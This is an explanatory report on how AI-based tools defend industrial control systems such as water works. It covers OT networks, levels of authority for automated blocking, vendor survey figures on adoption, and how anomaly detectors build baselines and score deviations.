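# How AI is used to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattack, and how far it may act alone

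## Control systems, their networks and the levels of authority a defence tool can have

Critical infrastructure means the services a society cannot do without for long, including electricity, drinking water, fuel, transport and much of manufacturing. Computers run much of the physical equipment behind these services, so an intruder who reaches the right computer can stop a pump or open a circuit breaker. Operators therefore watch the networks that connect the equipment, and some of their monitoring tools use artificial intelligence (AI). Some tools can also intervene, for example by cutting a suspicious connection. Deciding whether software should do that without a person's approval is harder in a plant than in an office, mostly because of the equipment.

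Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, while information technology (IT) handles business data such as e-mail, invoices and customer accounts. According to *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, early OT was separate from other networks and ran its own protocols on specialised hardware. It converged with IT as operators sought remote access and a view of production from head office, and as cheap standard networking replaced much of the older technology. These changes gave plants new functions but removed much of their isolation.

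### One command in a water works

Suppose an operator at a town's water works wants more water in a storage tower before the morning peak. She works at a human-machine interface, a screen that shows tanks, valves and pumps as a diagram with current readings. She raises the tower's target level, called a set point, from four metres to five.

Her screen is part of a SCADA system (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software through which operators watch and command many controllers from one place. The pumping station may be kilometres away, connected by radio, telephone line or cable. In a typical layout that Stouffer and colleagues describe, the SCADA server polls its remote sites at fixed intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new set points as needed.

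The new set point travels over the network as a very short message. Many plants use Modbus, a protocol that dates from 1979. Kumar and Vardhan (2025), in *Cyber security of OT networks*, list the parts of a Modbus message: the address of the receiving device, a function code that specifies an operation such as read or write, the data, and a field for detecting transmission errors. The server starts every exchange with a query, and the device replies. The error field can reveal that a message was garbled, but it can't prove who sent it. Most OT networks run without authentication or encryption, according to *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a paper by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four other federal bodies. In such a network, a controller will generally carry out a well-formed command from anyone who can reach it.

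The controller at the pumping station is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives valves, pumps or breakers by a fixed program. It repeatedly reads its inputs, runs the program and sets its outputs, usually completing each cycle within milliseconds. On the next cycle, the program compares the measured level with the new set point and switches on the pump because the level is a metre too low. When the level reaches five metres, the program switches the pump off. This control loop runs at the station. The control centre receives the result at the next poll, and if the link fails before then, the PLC can keep regulating the level to the last set point it received.

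Engineers commonly sort the parts of a control system into the Purdue levels, which run from the physical equipment up to the business offices.

| Purdue level | What belongs there | In the water works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Field devices | Level sensor, pump, valves |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC at the pumping station |
| 2 | Local supervision | SCADA server, operator's screen |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision | Archive of past levels and flows |
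| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Billing, e-mail, planning |

Operators use the levels to decide where to put barriers. Stouffer and colleagues advise firewall rules that allow connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a computer in the billing office cannot connect directly to a PLC. Many sites also put a buffer network, called a demilitarised zone, between the plant and business networks so that the two can exchange data without a direct connection. The type of AI used also differs by level. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from agencies in seven countries, places predictive machine learning mainly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5.

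Some plants have a safety instrumented system in addition to the control system. It has its own sensors, logic and valves or switches, and its only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. If the pressure in a refinery vessel climbs too high, it shuts the feed whatever the ordinary controller is doing. Engineers traditionally kept it physically separate so that it could do this, though some newer designs exchange data with the control system or share a device with it. Stouffer and colleagues say these systems are typical of chemical, refinery and nuclear processes, so a water works may not have one to protect against errors by its other systems or security tools.

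### Why a blocked message can do harm

Office security conventionally puts confidentiality first (outsiders must not read the data), then integrity (nobody must alter it), then availability (the system must keep running). Stouffer and colleagues reverse this order for a plant and put physical safety above all three. At the water works, an intruder learns little from reading the tower level but can leave the town without water by keeping the pump off for long enough. Confidentiality still matters, since network diagrams and control logic would help an attacker plan, but the other priorities come first when they conflict with it. CISA's zero-trust paper, for example, generally prefers digital signatures to full encryption on control networks, partly because an expired certificate need not halt operations if the messages remain readable.

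The same priorities keep old equipment in service. OT commonly lasts 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, and Stouffer and colleagues note that a system's life can exceed 20. Many processes run continuously, so operators have to schedule outages days or weeks ahead. Both the vendor and the operator must test a software update before it is installed, and the plant may then need to be validated again. Often a single vendor supports the equipment and may withdraw that support if the operator installs another company's security software. The controllers were built with only enough capacity for their industrial task and may lack the memory to run anything else. Villadiego, in *How AI protects critical infrastructure from emerging global threats*, writes that much of this infrastructure still runs on Windows 95, NT or XP. He heads a company that sells network monitoring,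 so he has a commercial interest in making this point, but the official documents also state that old and embedded devices often cannot run protective software.

Defenders therefore watch the network around the devices. A switch can copy all its traffic to a spare port, or a small device on the cable can copy the traffic passing through it, and a monitoring tool analyses the copy. This is called passive monitoring because the tool sends nothing into the network, so a fault in it should leave the pump running.

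Blocking, however, can cause the same loss of view and control as an attack if the tool stops legitimate messages. Suppose a water main bursts and the operator sends a command to stop the pump. A security tool misclassifies the command as an attack and drops it, so the PLC never receives it and the pump keeps feeding the broken main. If the tool also drops the PLC's replies, the operator's screen no longer shows the true state of the station. Stouffer and colleagues list blocked or delayed information among the incidents an OT system may face, with loss of view and loss of control as possible results.

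Damage can also spread to other infrastructure. In a hypothetical scenario from the same handbook, the microwave network behind a power grid's SCADA system fails. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the resulting imbalance causes blackouts that affect refineries and water treatment. The scenario involves a communications failure, but a security tool that isolated the wrong link could start the same sequence.

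Inaction can also be dangerous. Villadiego recounts that in late 2023 Iranian state-sponsored hackers reached internet-connected PLCs at American water facilities and locked the operators out. The utilities took systems offline and switched to manual operation. CISA's advice on containment therefore depends on the case. An intruder on a safety network may justify shutting down the whole process, because a financial loss is better than an injury, while continuing as normal may be justified if the intruder is on a disconnected engineering workstation. A defender has to know the process as well as the network to tell these situations apart.

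### Signatures, anomalies and kinds of AI

Signature detection compares network traffic with patterns from known attacks. It works well against familiar threats, and vendors have written signatures for several industrial protocols, including Modbus. It can miss attacks that match no known pattern. For example, an intruder who has taken over an operator's workstation can send a pump an ordinary stop command. Security specialists call this use of legitimate tools already on the site "living off the land".

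An anomaly detection tool learns a baseline, a description of the plant's normal behaviour, and flags departures from it, whether or not they match a known attack. It would flag a command to the pump from a laptop that had never before addressed the PLC, even if the command itself was ordinary. This method suits plants better than offices because the same machines exchange much the same messages every day. Rare events still cause false positives, which are alerts on harmless behaviour. If the learning period contained no flood, for example, the tool will flag the emergency pumps the first time they start. CISA describes a related approach, specification-based detection, in which engineers write down the valid range of behaviour instead of leaving software to infer it. This takes more knowledge of the process, but it can cover known failure states that a learning period might miss.

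In this report, AI covers several different techniques. Statistical models fit formulas to data under stated assumptions; one might flag a PLC that receives far more messages per minute than usual. Machine-learning detectors find patterns in data without explicit programming and can handle more complex relationships, such as which combinations of devices, commands and hours usually occur together. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, take in and produce text. They can turn a cryptic alert into a readable summary, but their makers usually build in some randomness, so the same alert may produce two different summaries. CISA's 2025 principles add that language models can fabricate plausible falsehoods and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

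An AI agent takes actions as well as producing output for someone to read. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance for IT environments from six agencies in five countries, describes agents as systems in which a model, often a language model, works with tools, data sources, memory and planning to pursue a goal without continuous human intervention. An agent told to investigate an alert at the water works might search the firewall logs, look up the laptop's owner, check the maintenance calendar and then block the laptop, choosing each step itself.

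A tool's sophistication, however, does not determine how much it may do. An intrusion prevention system can block traffic based only on a signature match, while an operator can give an elaborate agent read-only access and have it write reports.

### Four levels of authority

A defence tool's level of authority is what it may do on its own. Four levels are enough to describe the tools in use. An incident in which an unfamiliar laptop sends a stop command to the pump's PLC illustrates all four.

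| Level of authority | What the tool does | Who makes the block happen |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Raises an alert about the laptop's command | A person, after working out what to do |
| Recommend | Proposes blocking the laptop at the firewall | A person, by changing the firewall |
| Act after approval | Prepares the block and applies it when the engineer on shift agrees | The tool, with a person in the loop |
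| Act alone | Applies the block at once and reports it | The tool, with a person on the loop or out of it |

With a human in the loop, the system does nothing until a person has approved that particular action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody is in a position to intervene before the action takes effect or does its damage. At the two lowest levels of authority, the tool takes no action that could need approval, but many writers use "human in the loop" there too. CISA's 2025 principles, for instance, apply the phrase to operators who feed an AI system's recommendations into their usual procedure for making changes. A vendor who says its product keeps a human in the loop may therefore mean anything from a tool that only makes suggestions to one that acts once a person approves.

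Whether a supervisor is on the loop or out of it depends on the time available to intervene as much as on the job description. A supervisor who can reverse a block within a minute has real control if the tower takes an hour to run low, but can only repair the consequences if the blocked message was meant to stop a machine within a second. CISA similarly warns that when AI directly influences a control process, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

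A tool's authority can also vary by action and by location. The same product may block traffic on its own at the boundary with the business network but only raise alerts about traffic between the SCADA server and the PLCs. Stouffer and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement. They say operators should weigh the effect of automated responses before deploying intrusion prevention, and may want to place it higher up in the network, for example at the demilitarised zone. Wiring can also limit a tool's authority, whatever its software can do. A tool that receives only a copy of the traffic cannot stop a message unless someone also connects it to a firewall or switch that can.

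Opinions differ on what a defence tool should be allowed to do without human approval. Villadiego argues that people cannot keep pace with attackers who use AI, and that AI on the network should cut harmful connections before an intruder crosses into the control system, leaving experts to guide the final operational decisions. That would give the AI the highest level of authority over cutting connections. The Australian Signals Directorate would require human approval before an agent takes any high-impact action, and wants system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide which actions need it. How far the two positions differ depends on whether cutting a link at the plant's edge counts as high-impact.

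Which level of authority operators give the tools they deploy, and why they do not give more, are factual questions. A tool may stay at a low level because the law forbids more, the equipment gives it no way to act, official guidance advises against it, or the people who run the plant do not trust it. A new statute would remove the first limit, a new firewall the second, revised guidance the third, and a few years of good results the fourth.

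## How many operators use AI for defence and what they let it do

Security vendors pay for most surveys on AI in plant defence. The most relevant is *AI in OT Cybersecurity Industry Survey 2026* (2026), an online questionnaire by Takepoint Research, an analyst firm that covers only industrial cybersecurity. Nozomi Networks, which sells OT monitoring, published the results in July 2026 in a press release, *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026). The company sponsored the survey with BlastWave, which sells network protection for plants, and the trade publication Industrial Cyber.

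Of the respondents, 87.7% were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT cybersecurity, but only 7.9% had deployed it for several security functions. Much of that gap comes from the wording, because the higher figure includes companies that only plan to use AI, while the lower one excludes operators that use it daily for a single function, such as flagging odd traffic. The press release does not give the share with any AI in daily use, which lies somewhere between the two.

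### What plants use AI for

Takepoint Research also asked which security functions each organisation was using AI for, and respondents could choose more than one. One option concerned the security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that receive security alerts, investigate them and decide on a response.

| OT security function | Share applying AI to it |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and alerting | 33.8% |
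| Network monitoring and anomaly detection | 31.5% |
| Support for the SOC | 24.5% |
| Incident response and triage | 22.2% |

In most of this work, the tool only observes or recommends, which are the two lowest levels of authority. "Incident response" could include blocking a connection, but Nozomi Networks says AI generally sorts large volumes of data and helps experienced staff investigate and set priorities.

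The table probably overstates routine use. Its four shares add up to 112%. If only 7.9% of respondents used AI in more than one function, at least 88% would have to be using it in one or more to reach that total. That is slightly more than the share who were even planning to use it. The most likely explanation is that respondents also ticked functions in which they were only trying AI out.

The figures for AI agents are lower. Nearly half of respondents had at least formally evaluated agentic AI for an OT security function, 16.2% were running a pilot or proof of concept, and 5.0% had an agent in production. The questionnaire defined agentic AI as "AI that can take actions without step-by-step human instruction". This covers both an agent with read-only access that looks up an unfamiliar laptop in the firewall logs and drafts a report, and an agent that blocks the laptop. So at most 5.0% of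 respondents had agents in production that could block on their own. This figure doesn't include simpler automatic blocking, which needs no agent.

One of Takepoint Research's twelve questions asked whether organisations had a defined human-in-the-loop protocol for AI-driven decisions that could affect safety, availability or physical processes. The press release doesn't give the answers, but it reports that only 11.9% had a formal, reviewed map of which AI decisions could directly change a physical process, interfere with a safety system or interrupt operations.

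That mapping matters even where AI only gives advice. At a water works, a false summary of an alert might persuade an engineer to shut down a healthy pump. Industrial Cyber, in a brief for an article on the survey, called this kind of influence on staff the immediate concern, ahead of autonomous control. An operator also needs the mapping to follow the Australian Signals Directorate's advice on human approval for high-impact actions, because the operator must first identify those actions.

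### How far to trust the Takepoint figures

The press release gives no sample size. If everyone answered every question, the smallest sample that could produce all thirteen percentages published to one decimal place is 302 people. In a sample of 302, 7.9% is 24 people, 5.0% is 15 and 11.9% is 36. Some larger samples would also fit, so this size is an inference. If it is right, the evidence for agents in production consists of 15 answers, and even a random sample of 302 would only narrow the true share to between about 3% and 8%.

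Nothing suggests the sample was random. The questionnaire took four to five minutes and offered participants first access to the results, which would appeal most to people already interested in AI. Each person answered anonymously for a whole organisation, and someone in head office may not know what runs at a remote pumping station. People may also disagree about what counts as AI, since an engineer who has used an anomaly detector for years may consider it ordinary monitoring.

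The form promised "No vendor agenda", yet the press release quotes the chief executives of both sponsoring vendors. One urges defenders to adopt AI to keep pace with attackers, and the other promotes his company's method of hiding equipment from intruders. Sponsorship doesn't make the numbers false, but it does give the sponsors a say in which results reach the public. Both headline figures are useful to a seller, who can cite the 87.7% to persuade a hesitant buyer that everyone else is moving and the 7.9% to suggest that there is still time to get ahead.

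Surveys that sample different people and ask a broader question can produce very different figures. Claroty, which sells OT security, reports in *New Research Finds 58% of Cyber-Physical System Operators* (2026) that 70% of the 2,000 founders, executives and managers surveyed said their organisations used AI in operational environments. That figure covers AI for any purpose, including running the plant more efficiently. The respondents had a say in buying technology, but many may never handle a security alert.

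### What security teams in general allow

The best figures on how much authority AI has come from security teams in general. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) asked 1,540 people in 14 countries how much autonomy AI had in their security operations centre (SOC). Darktrace, which sells AI security tools that can isolate attacks, ran the online survey with the research firm AimPoint Group in October and November 2025. In the table, remediation means acting against a threat, for instance by cutting a machine off from the network, and a CISO is a chief information security officer.

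| What AI may do in the SOC | All | CISOs | IT managers | Security architects | Threat analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act independently, including some remediation | 14% | 18% | 15% | 9% | 9% |
| Act with human approval | 70% | 75% | 71% | 61% | 58% |
| Recommend only | 13% | 5% | 12% | 25% | 27% |
| Play no role in decisions | 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Not sure | 1% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 4% |

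Executives reported twice as much independent action as analysts did. The gap was wider, but in the other direction, for AI that only recommends actions, which 27% of analysts reported but only 5% of CISOs. Darktrace, itself an AI vendor, suspects that leaders believe their organisations have the most advanced technology while practitioners take a more realistic view. It warns that executives may be more susceptible to "AI-washing", the selling of ordinary products as AI. The survey can't show which group is right, because it did not compare executives and analysts from the same organisations. Some analysts may never notice a tool that blocks threats before an alert reaches them.

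Leaders and managers made up about three-quarters of the sample, so the overall figures mostly reflect their view. If the analysts' answers are more reliable, 9% is the better estimate of the share that lets AI act alone. Even the 14% includes any SOC where AI takes "some" remediation actions, which could mean only quarantining a suspicious e-mail.

In the same survey, 67% said they used agentic AI. If both answers are accurate, most organisations with agents still make them wait for approval. 74% said they were limiting AI's autonomy until it could better explain its output. But 89% said they already had good visibility into the reasoning behind that output, so a lack of explanations is unlikely to be the only reason for the limits. Companies are also reluctant to give AI autonomy in ordinary IT operations. *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (Pogorelec,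 2026) reported that 77% hesitate to let AI act without human approval.

The two main surveys cannot be meaningfully combined, for example by applying Darktrace's 14% to the plants that Takepoint Research counted as AI users. Takepoint Research asked people concerned with plant security how far they had got with adopting AI, while Darktrace asked IT security staff across many industries what AI was allowed to do. A company may let AI isolate an office laptop, which interrupts one person's work, but forbid it to isolate a SCADA server, which can leave operators unable to see or control a process.

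Some companies also use one SOC for both offices and plants. Wavestone's *Cybersecurity monitoring for OT*, a consultancy's comparison of about 15 industrial clients, notes that a central SOC responsible for plants may lack tools or expertise suited to them. A respondent could truthfully tell Darktrace that AI acts alone in such a SOC even if that AI receives no data from the plant. Operators are probably more cautious about letting AI act alone in plants than in offices, because a wrong block can disrupt a physical process, but neither survey measures the difference.

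### How few plant networks anyone monitors

Few plants monitor the traffic on their control networks. This limits how many can use AI to spot intruders there, because a detector needs that traffic to learn a baseline.

The most detailed figures come from *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a survey of 330 professionals for the SANS Institute, a security training and research organisation. (ICS stands for industrial control systems, the core of OT.) Only 49% had detection tools specific to OT, and 26% of those who had them rated them highly effective. Full visibility was less common closer to the equipment, with 20% reporting it at Purdue level 3, the site-wide systems, and 10% at level 2, where a water works has its SCADA server and operator's screen. Eighteen per cent said their programme covered all or most of their remote sites, such as pumping stations.

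Only 13% of respondents could follow an attack from the first break-in to its effect on the physical process, while 42% had partial visibility with major gaps. Coverage is thinnest in the part of the network that would carry an intruder's command to stop a pump. Only 12% said they had newly deployed or significantly expanded software that coordinates and automates responses in OT in the past year, the lowest share for any technology on the survey's list.

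The true picture may be worse, because people who answer a survey on OT security tend to work for organisations that employ someone to look after it. The survey also had sponsors with something to sell. Dragos, which sells OT monitoring and investigates incidents in plants, acknowledges in its *5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security* (2025) that it was one of them. Christopher once worked at Dragos as a director.

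Dragos's own estimate is far lower. Its article *OT Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) states that fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have meaningful monitoring, but does not explain how the company arrived at this or what "meaningful" requires. Results from Dragos's work with clients are easier to interpret. *Launched* (2026), an article presenting its annual report, states that 46% of assessments found adequate network monitoring. Companies that pay for an assessment are probably better prepared than most, so the worldwide share could be much lower even if that figure is accurate.

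Other Dragos material contradicts these numbers. The web page for Dragos' *2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review* (2026) states that 30% of OT networks have visibility. WaterISAC, which shares security information with water utilities, repeated that figure in *Dragos Releases 2026 OT Cybersecurity Year in Review Report* (2026). In both earlier articles, however, 30% is the share of incident investigations that began because someone noticed an unexplained problem in operations. Slides for manufacturers by Dragos (2026) give 46% as the share of engagements with visibility gaps, the reverse of what the article reports. The articles deserve more weight because they at least specify what Dragos counted.

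Wavestone's sample is small, at roughly 15 clients, but its argument does not centre on a monitoring product. All of the clients had detection tools on their IT networks, while only a third extended monitoring to the lower industrial layers. Wavestone explains that each sensor needs a listening point chosen for that site, and local staff may lack the documents or knowledge to choose one. Once installed, sensors also tend to raise many false positives, and someone has to write rules to filter them. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 43% of respondents to the 2026 SANS survey named budget as the main barrier to expanding dedicated OT detection platforms.

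### Whether monitoring has to come before AI

In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Robert Lee (2026), the chief executive and co-founder of Dragos, argues that operators should install OT monitoring before they add AI. He is mainly concerned with AI that helps to run a plant, such as software that makes decisions for a battery or wind farm. When something goes wrong there, engineers have to find the cause to restart safely and prevent a repeat. Many already cannot, because nobody recorded what happened on the network. AI adds another possible cause. After an unexpected shutdown, these engineers would have no data to tell whether the cause was an attack, a broken part, an authorised change or a mistake by the AI.

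The claim about missing records is well supported. Commands on a control network leave no trace unless something captures them as they pass, and Dragos's investigators often found that the data they needed had never been recorded. Lee's evidence for the benefits of monitoring is weaker. He reports that industrial organisations with comprehensive OT visibility detected and contained ransomware (malicious software that locks up systems for payment) in an average of five days, against 42 days across the industry. Organisations that can afford full monitoring probably also have more staff, better backups and rehearsed plans, which would explain some of the 37-day difference, but the comparison cannot show how much.

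Lee also has a product to sell, and Dragos' *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026), his longer version of the argument, recommends the company's platform by name. The paper also gives two reasons why plants go unmonitored that have little to do with technology. Some operators wrongly believe their IT monitoring covers the plant, and some boards and regulatory commissions limit what operators may spend on OT security.

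The argument changes for AI used in defence, because an anomaly detector is itself a form of monitoring, and an operator often buys the sensors and the software that learns from them as one product. It would make little sense to finish installing the sensors before starting on the software. The operator first needs a feed of traffic from the right places and somebody who knows the process well enough to judge the alerts. Dragos found that 82% of organisations lacked clear criteria for when an operational anomaly should prompt a cyber investigation.

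Industrial Cyber's *SME Questionnaire Form*, a brief for experts contributing to an article on the Takepoint findings, goes further than Lee and attributes the delay to architecture rather than reluctance. It lists old systems, patchy data, thin staffing and vendors still learning the OT market. This explanation of why so few plants have any AI defence fits the monitoring figures. On any of these estimates, a large share of plants have nothing installed that could detect an intruder, so a law against automatic blocking makes no practical difference to them.

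The lack of sensors in plants explains less about how much authority AI gets once it is in place. Office networks have had detection tools for years, and all of Wavestone's clients had them, yet most of the security teams in Darktrace's survey still made AI wait for a person's approval. More sensors would let more plants use AI to detect intruders, but the office figures give little reason to expect those plants to let it act alone.

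## How anomaly detection learns normal behaviour in a plant

An anomaly detector needs sensors on the plant's control network. Most products copy the traffic, decode the messages, and build a baseline from several weeks of them. They then score new traffic against the baseline and raise an alert when a score passes a threshold. Many detectors also examine the readings inside the messages, such as the level in a water tower, to check that the physical process is behaving as it should.

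### Copying the traffic

The two usual ways to copy traffic are through a mirror port, which is a spare port on a switch, and a network tap, which is a device on the cable, according to the SANS Institute paper *Passive Analysis of Process Control Networks* (2018). A mirror port needs only a change of settings, but the switch drops some of the copies if the watched ports carry more traffic than the mirror port can handle. A tap copies everything on its cable, but a technician has to unplug the cable to install it, so a plant that runs day and night may have to wait for its next planned outage.

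Where a detector listens limits what it can find. *Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS* (2026), a review of 40 studies from Riga Technical University, puts passive listening points at the demilitarised zone, on the SCADA network and next to the controllers. Sensors and valves at Purdue level 0 have no listening point, so the detector typically depends on what the controllers report about them. At the water works, a listening point at the plant's edge would pick up a connection from the billing office but miss a laptop that an intruder plugs in at the pumping station.

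Nozomi Networks' *In 2026, AI-Powered Cybersecurity for OT & IoT Is Table Stakes* describes passive copying of wired traffic as the long-standing standard in OT and argues that it is no longer enough. The company recommends adding sensors for wireless networks and individual computers. It has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells monitoring, but the technical point is sound, since a tap on a cable cannot pick up radio traffic sent directly between two devices.

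### One-way links out of the plant

The people who analyse the copy often work outside the plant, in a head office or at a security company. Some operators send them the data through a data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source on the plant side, a light detector on the far side and a single optical fibre between them. Nothing on the far side can send light into the fibre, so changing the software cannot reverse the link.

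Most network software relies on replies to what it sends, so a one-way data diode needs a computer at each end. The computer in the plant collects the data, supplies the expected replies locally and transmits the data. The computer outside reassembles the stream and passes it to the detector. If a packet is lost, the receiving computer cannot request it again, so the sender may transmit important data more than once.

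The missing return path also prevents the detector from acting on the process. If an unfamiliar laptop sends a stop command to the pump, the detector can alert the SOC, but it cannot drop the command, change a firewall rule or restart the pump. Somebody has to phone the plant or reach the firewall by another route, however capable the software is. The benefit is that an intruder who takes over the detector can learn a good deal about the plant but cannot send anything into it through the diode.

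An operator could run a second connection from the detector back to the plant's firewall. This would let the detector block the laptop, but it would also reopen a path into the control network that the diode was meant to close.

A one-way link also rules out active scanning, in which the tool sends queries to devices and reads their responses. Darktrace's *Secure your critical infrastructure with Adaptive AI* lists both passive and active scanning as sources for its inventory of equipment. Dragos' *The Vital Role of xOT-Native Network Visibility and Security Monitoring* (2026), a white paper promoting the company's own platform, describes active collection for places where passive monitoring leaves gaps, which a one-way link would also block. Many products that vendors describe as passive are therefore passive only when the operator configures them that way.

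### Reading the messages

The copy consists of raw bytes, which a program called a parser has to translate. The Modbus command that raises the tower's set point from four metres to five is eight bytes long on a serial line, and in hexadecimal it could look like this.

| Bytes | Field | Decoded value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Address of the device | 17 |
| 06 | Function code | Write one register |
| 00 01 | Register address | 1 |
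| 01 F4 | Data | 500 |
| Two further bytes | Error check | Calculated from the rest |

On an Ethernet network, the same address, function code, register and value travel inside an ordinary network packet. The parser can report that a computer told device 17 to write 500 into register 1. The message doesn't show that register 1 holds the tower's set point in centimetres, so that information has to come from the plant's documents or an engineer. Without that information, a detector can still learn which computer usually writes to the register and what values it usually writes.

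DNP3 (Distributed Network Protocol 3), which many electricity and water utilities use, is more complicated to parse. A device can report a change without being polled, and its report can include a time stamp. An operator's command may also take two messages, one to select a breaker and another to operate it, so the parser has to store the first to interpret the second.

Decoding every protocol in a plant is a large task, because many manufacturers have their own. Dragos reports that its platform monitors more than 600 industrial protocols and records the function codes and system commands in them. Darktrace's *DETECT/OT Product Brief* reports coverage of Modbus, DNP3 and more than 100 others. These counts are hard to compare, because a parser that only recognises a protocol counts the same as one that decodes every command in it. The same packets also yield an inventory of the equipment.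 According to Nozomi Networks' *Guardian Administrator Guide* (2026), the company's main sensor collects details including each device's type, serial number and firmware version.

Academic detectors make less use of all this. *Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS* compared ten recent studies. Eight used information about the physical process, such as plant states, but only two used the meaning of protocol commands, and only slightly. Researchers are therefore often testing a different sort of detector from the ones operators buy, so published accuracy figures may not hold for commercial products.

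### The learning period and the score

Once the detector can read the messages, it records what is normal. *Learning*, a page in Nozomi Networks' technical manual, divides this into network learning and process learning. Network learning covers the devices, the links between them, the protocols on each link and the function codes that one device sends to another. At the water works, the baseline might include the SCADA server reading from the pumping station every five seconds and writing a new set point a few times a day.

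Much of this baseline is a list, so detecting an unfamiliar laptop does not require elaborate AI. OPSWAT's *Anomaly Detection*, documentation for another OT security product, describes such a baseline, made up of the devices and connections that the software recorded during the learning period. The software raises an alert when a new device appears or when a known device stays inactive for longer than it ever has before. Inactivity can be as informative as a strange command, because it may mean that an attacker or a fault has cut the device off.

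For a quantity such as the number of messages per minute, the detector scores how far each new value is from the average. Suppose the PLC receives an average of 12 messages a minute during the learning period, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1. If it receives 20 in a later minute, that minute scores 8 because 20 is eight standard deviations above the average, and a detector with a threshold of 4 raises an alert. A lower threshold catches subtler intrusions but produces more false positives.

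Some more complex detectors calculate the score with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a stretch of traffic into a few numbers and then reconstructs the original from them. Engineers train it on normal traffic only, so it reconstructs familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, and the size of the error serves as the score. Other designs run a quick test first. *Explainable hybrid intrusion detection for SCADA/ICS* describes a 2017 system by Feng and colleagues in which a compact lookup table screens the packets before a neural network analyses their sequence over time. Classification took 0.03 milliseconds, so this kind of detection need not be slow.

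Detectors learn normal behaviour rather than examples of attacks, mainly because a working plant has few attacks to learn from. According to the Riga review, collecting enough labelled attack data in operation is impractical. But without attacks to test the threshold on, the engineer setting it has little to go by except the number of false positives.

Microsoft's *Create a learned baseline of OT alerts* describes how this works in Defender for IoT, the company's monitoring product for plants. Learning normally takes two to six weeks, depending on the size and complexity of the network. During that time the sensor already raises alerts for malware, protocol violations and operational problems. It does not yet raise alerts for departures from the baseline, such as unauthorised use of specific function codes, because the baseline is still incomplete. Someone then switches learning mode off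 manually, and the sensor enters a "dynamic" stage, in which it activates the remaining alerts type by type as each part of the baseline proves stable. After that, it moves into full operation.

The system treats whatever happens in those weeks as normal. If an intruder is already sending commands from a hijacked workstation, the baseline will include them unless another kind of alert exposes the intruder. A few weeks of data also leave out seasonal changes, such as the pumping schedule for a hot July. Devices that join later get their own learning period, which lasts seven days in Microsoft's product. This suggests that an intruder's device could trigger only the other kinds of alert during its first week.

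Most products combine the baseline with other methods. Nozomi Networks' *Alerts and Incidents Reference Guide* (2024) lists learned behaviour as one of four categories of alert, alongside protocol validations, built-in checks and custom checks. Each type of alert starts with a basic risk score, which the software adjusts for factors such as whether the devices are already in the baseline. Dragos also uses four methods, which look for deviations from modelled behaviour, changed device settings, known malicious infrastructure and the typical behaviour of attackers. It warns that generic anomaly detection without context wears analysts out with alerts.

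*Securing Manufacturing Industrial Control Systems* (McCarthy, Powell and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of four commercial anomaly detection products at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The team used two laboratory systems, a pair of robot arms that tend machines and a simulated chemical plant. They installed the products one at a time and ran 53 anomaly scenarios, including an unknown device on the network, an unauthorised change to a PLC's program and Modbus function codes that the protocol does not define. One product ran software on the computers themselves, so its scenarios included the insertion of a USB stick, which a network tap would ordinarily miss. The test demonstrated what such tools can notice, but the team chose the anomalies in advance, so the scenarios do not measure how the products would cope with an attacker's own choices.

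### Checking the readings against the process

If a hijacked workstation sends ordinary commands at ordinary times, its traffic may match the network baseline. The intrusion may still be detectable in the physical process. Replies from the PLC carry readings such as levels and pump states, so a detector that decodes them can compare each reading with a prediction.

For the water tower, the prediction can come from simple physics. Suppose the tower has a surface area of 50 square metres, the pump adds one cubic metre of water a minute and the town draws half a cubic metre. The net gain of half a cubic metre should raise the level by one centimetre a minute. Each minute, the detector adds one centimetre to the last measured level and compares the result with the new measurement. The difference is called the residual, r. Where the physics is too complicated to write down, engineers can train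 a model on past readings instead.

Small residuals are normal, because sensors are imprecise and demand varies. An alarm on every residual above some low limit would go off constantly, while a high limit would miss a modest error that persists. A running sum avoids both problems by adding up the evidence over time:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + |r_t| − k)

Here S_t is the sum at step t, and |r_t| is the size of the residual, whether the level is too high or too low. The allowance k is the largest residual that counts as ordinary. Residuals smaller than k reduce the sum and larger ones increase it, but the sum never falls below zero. The detector raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold h.

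Suppose k is 0.5 centimetres and h is 2. In the third minute an intruder slows the pump to about a third of its normal rate while the screen still shows it at full speed.

| Minute | Size of residual (cm) | Calculation | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0 + 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0 + 1.2 − 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.7 + 1.4 − 0.5 | 1.6 |
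| 5 | 1.3 | 1.6 + 1.3 − 0.5 | 2.4, alarm |

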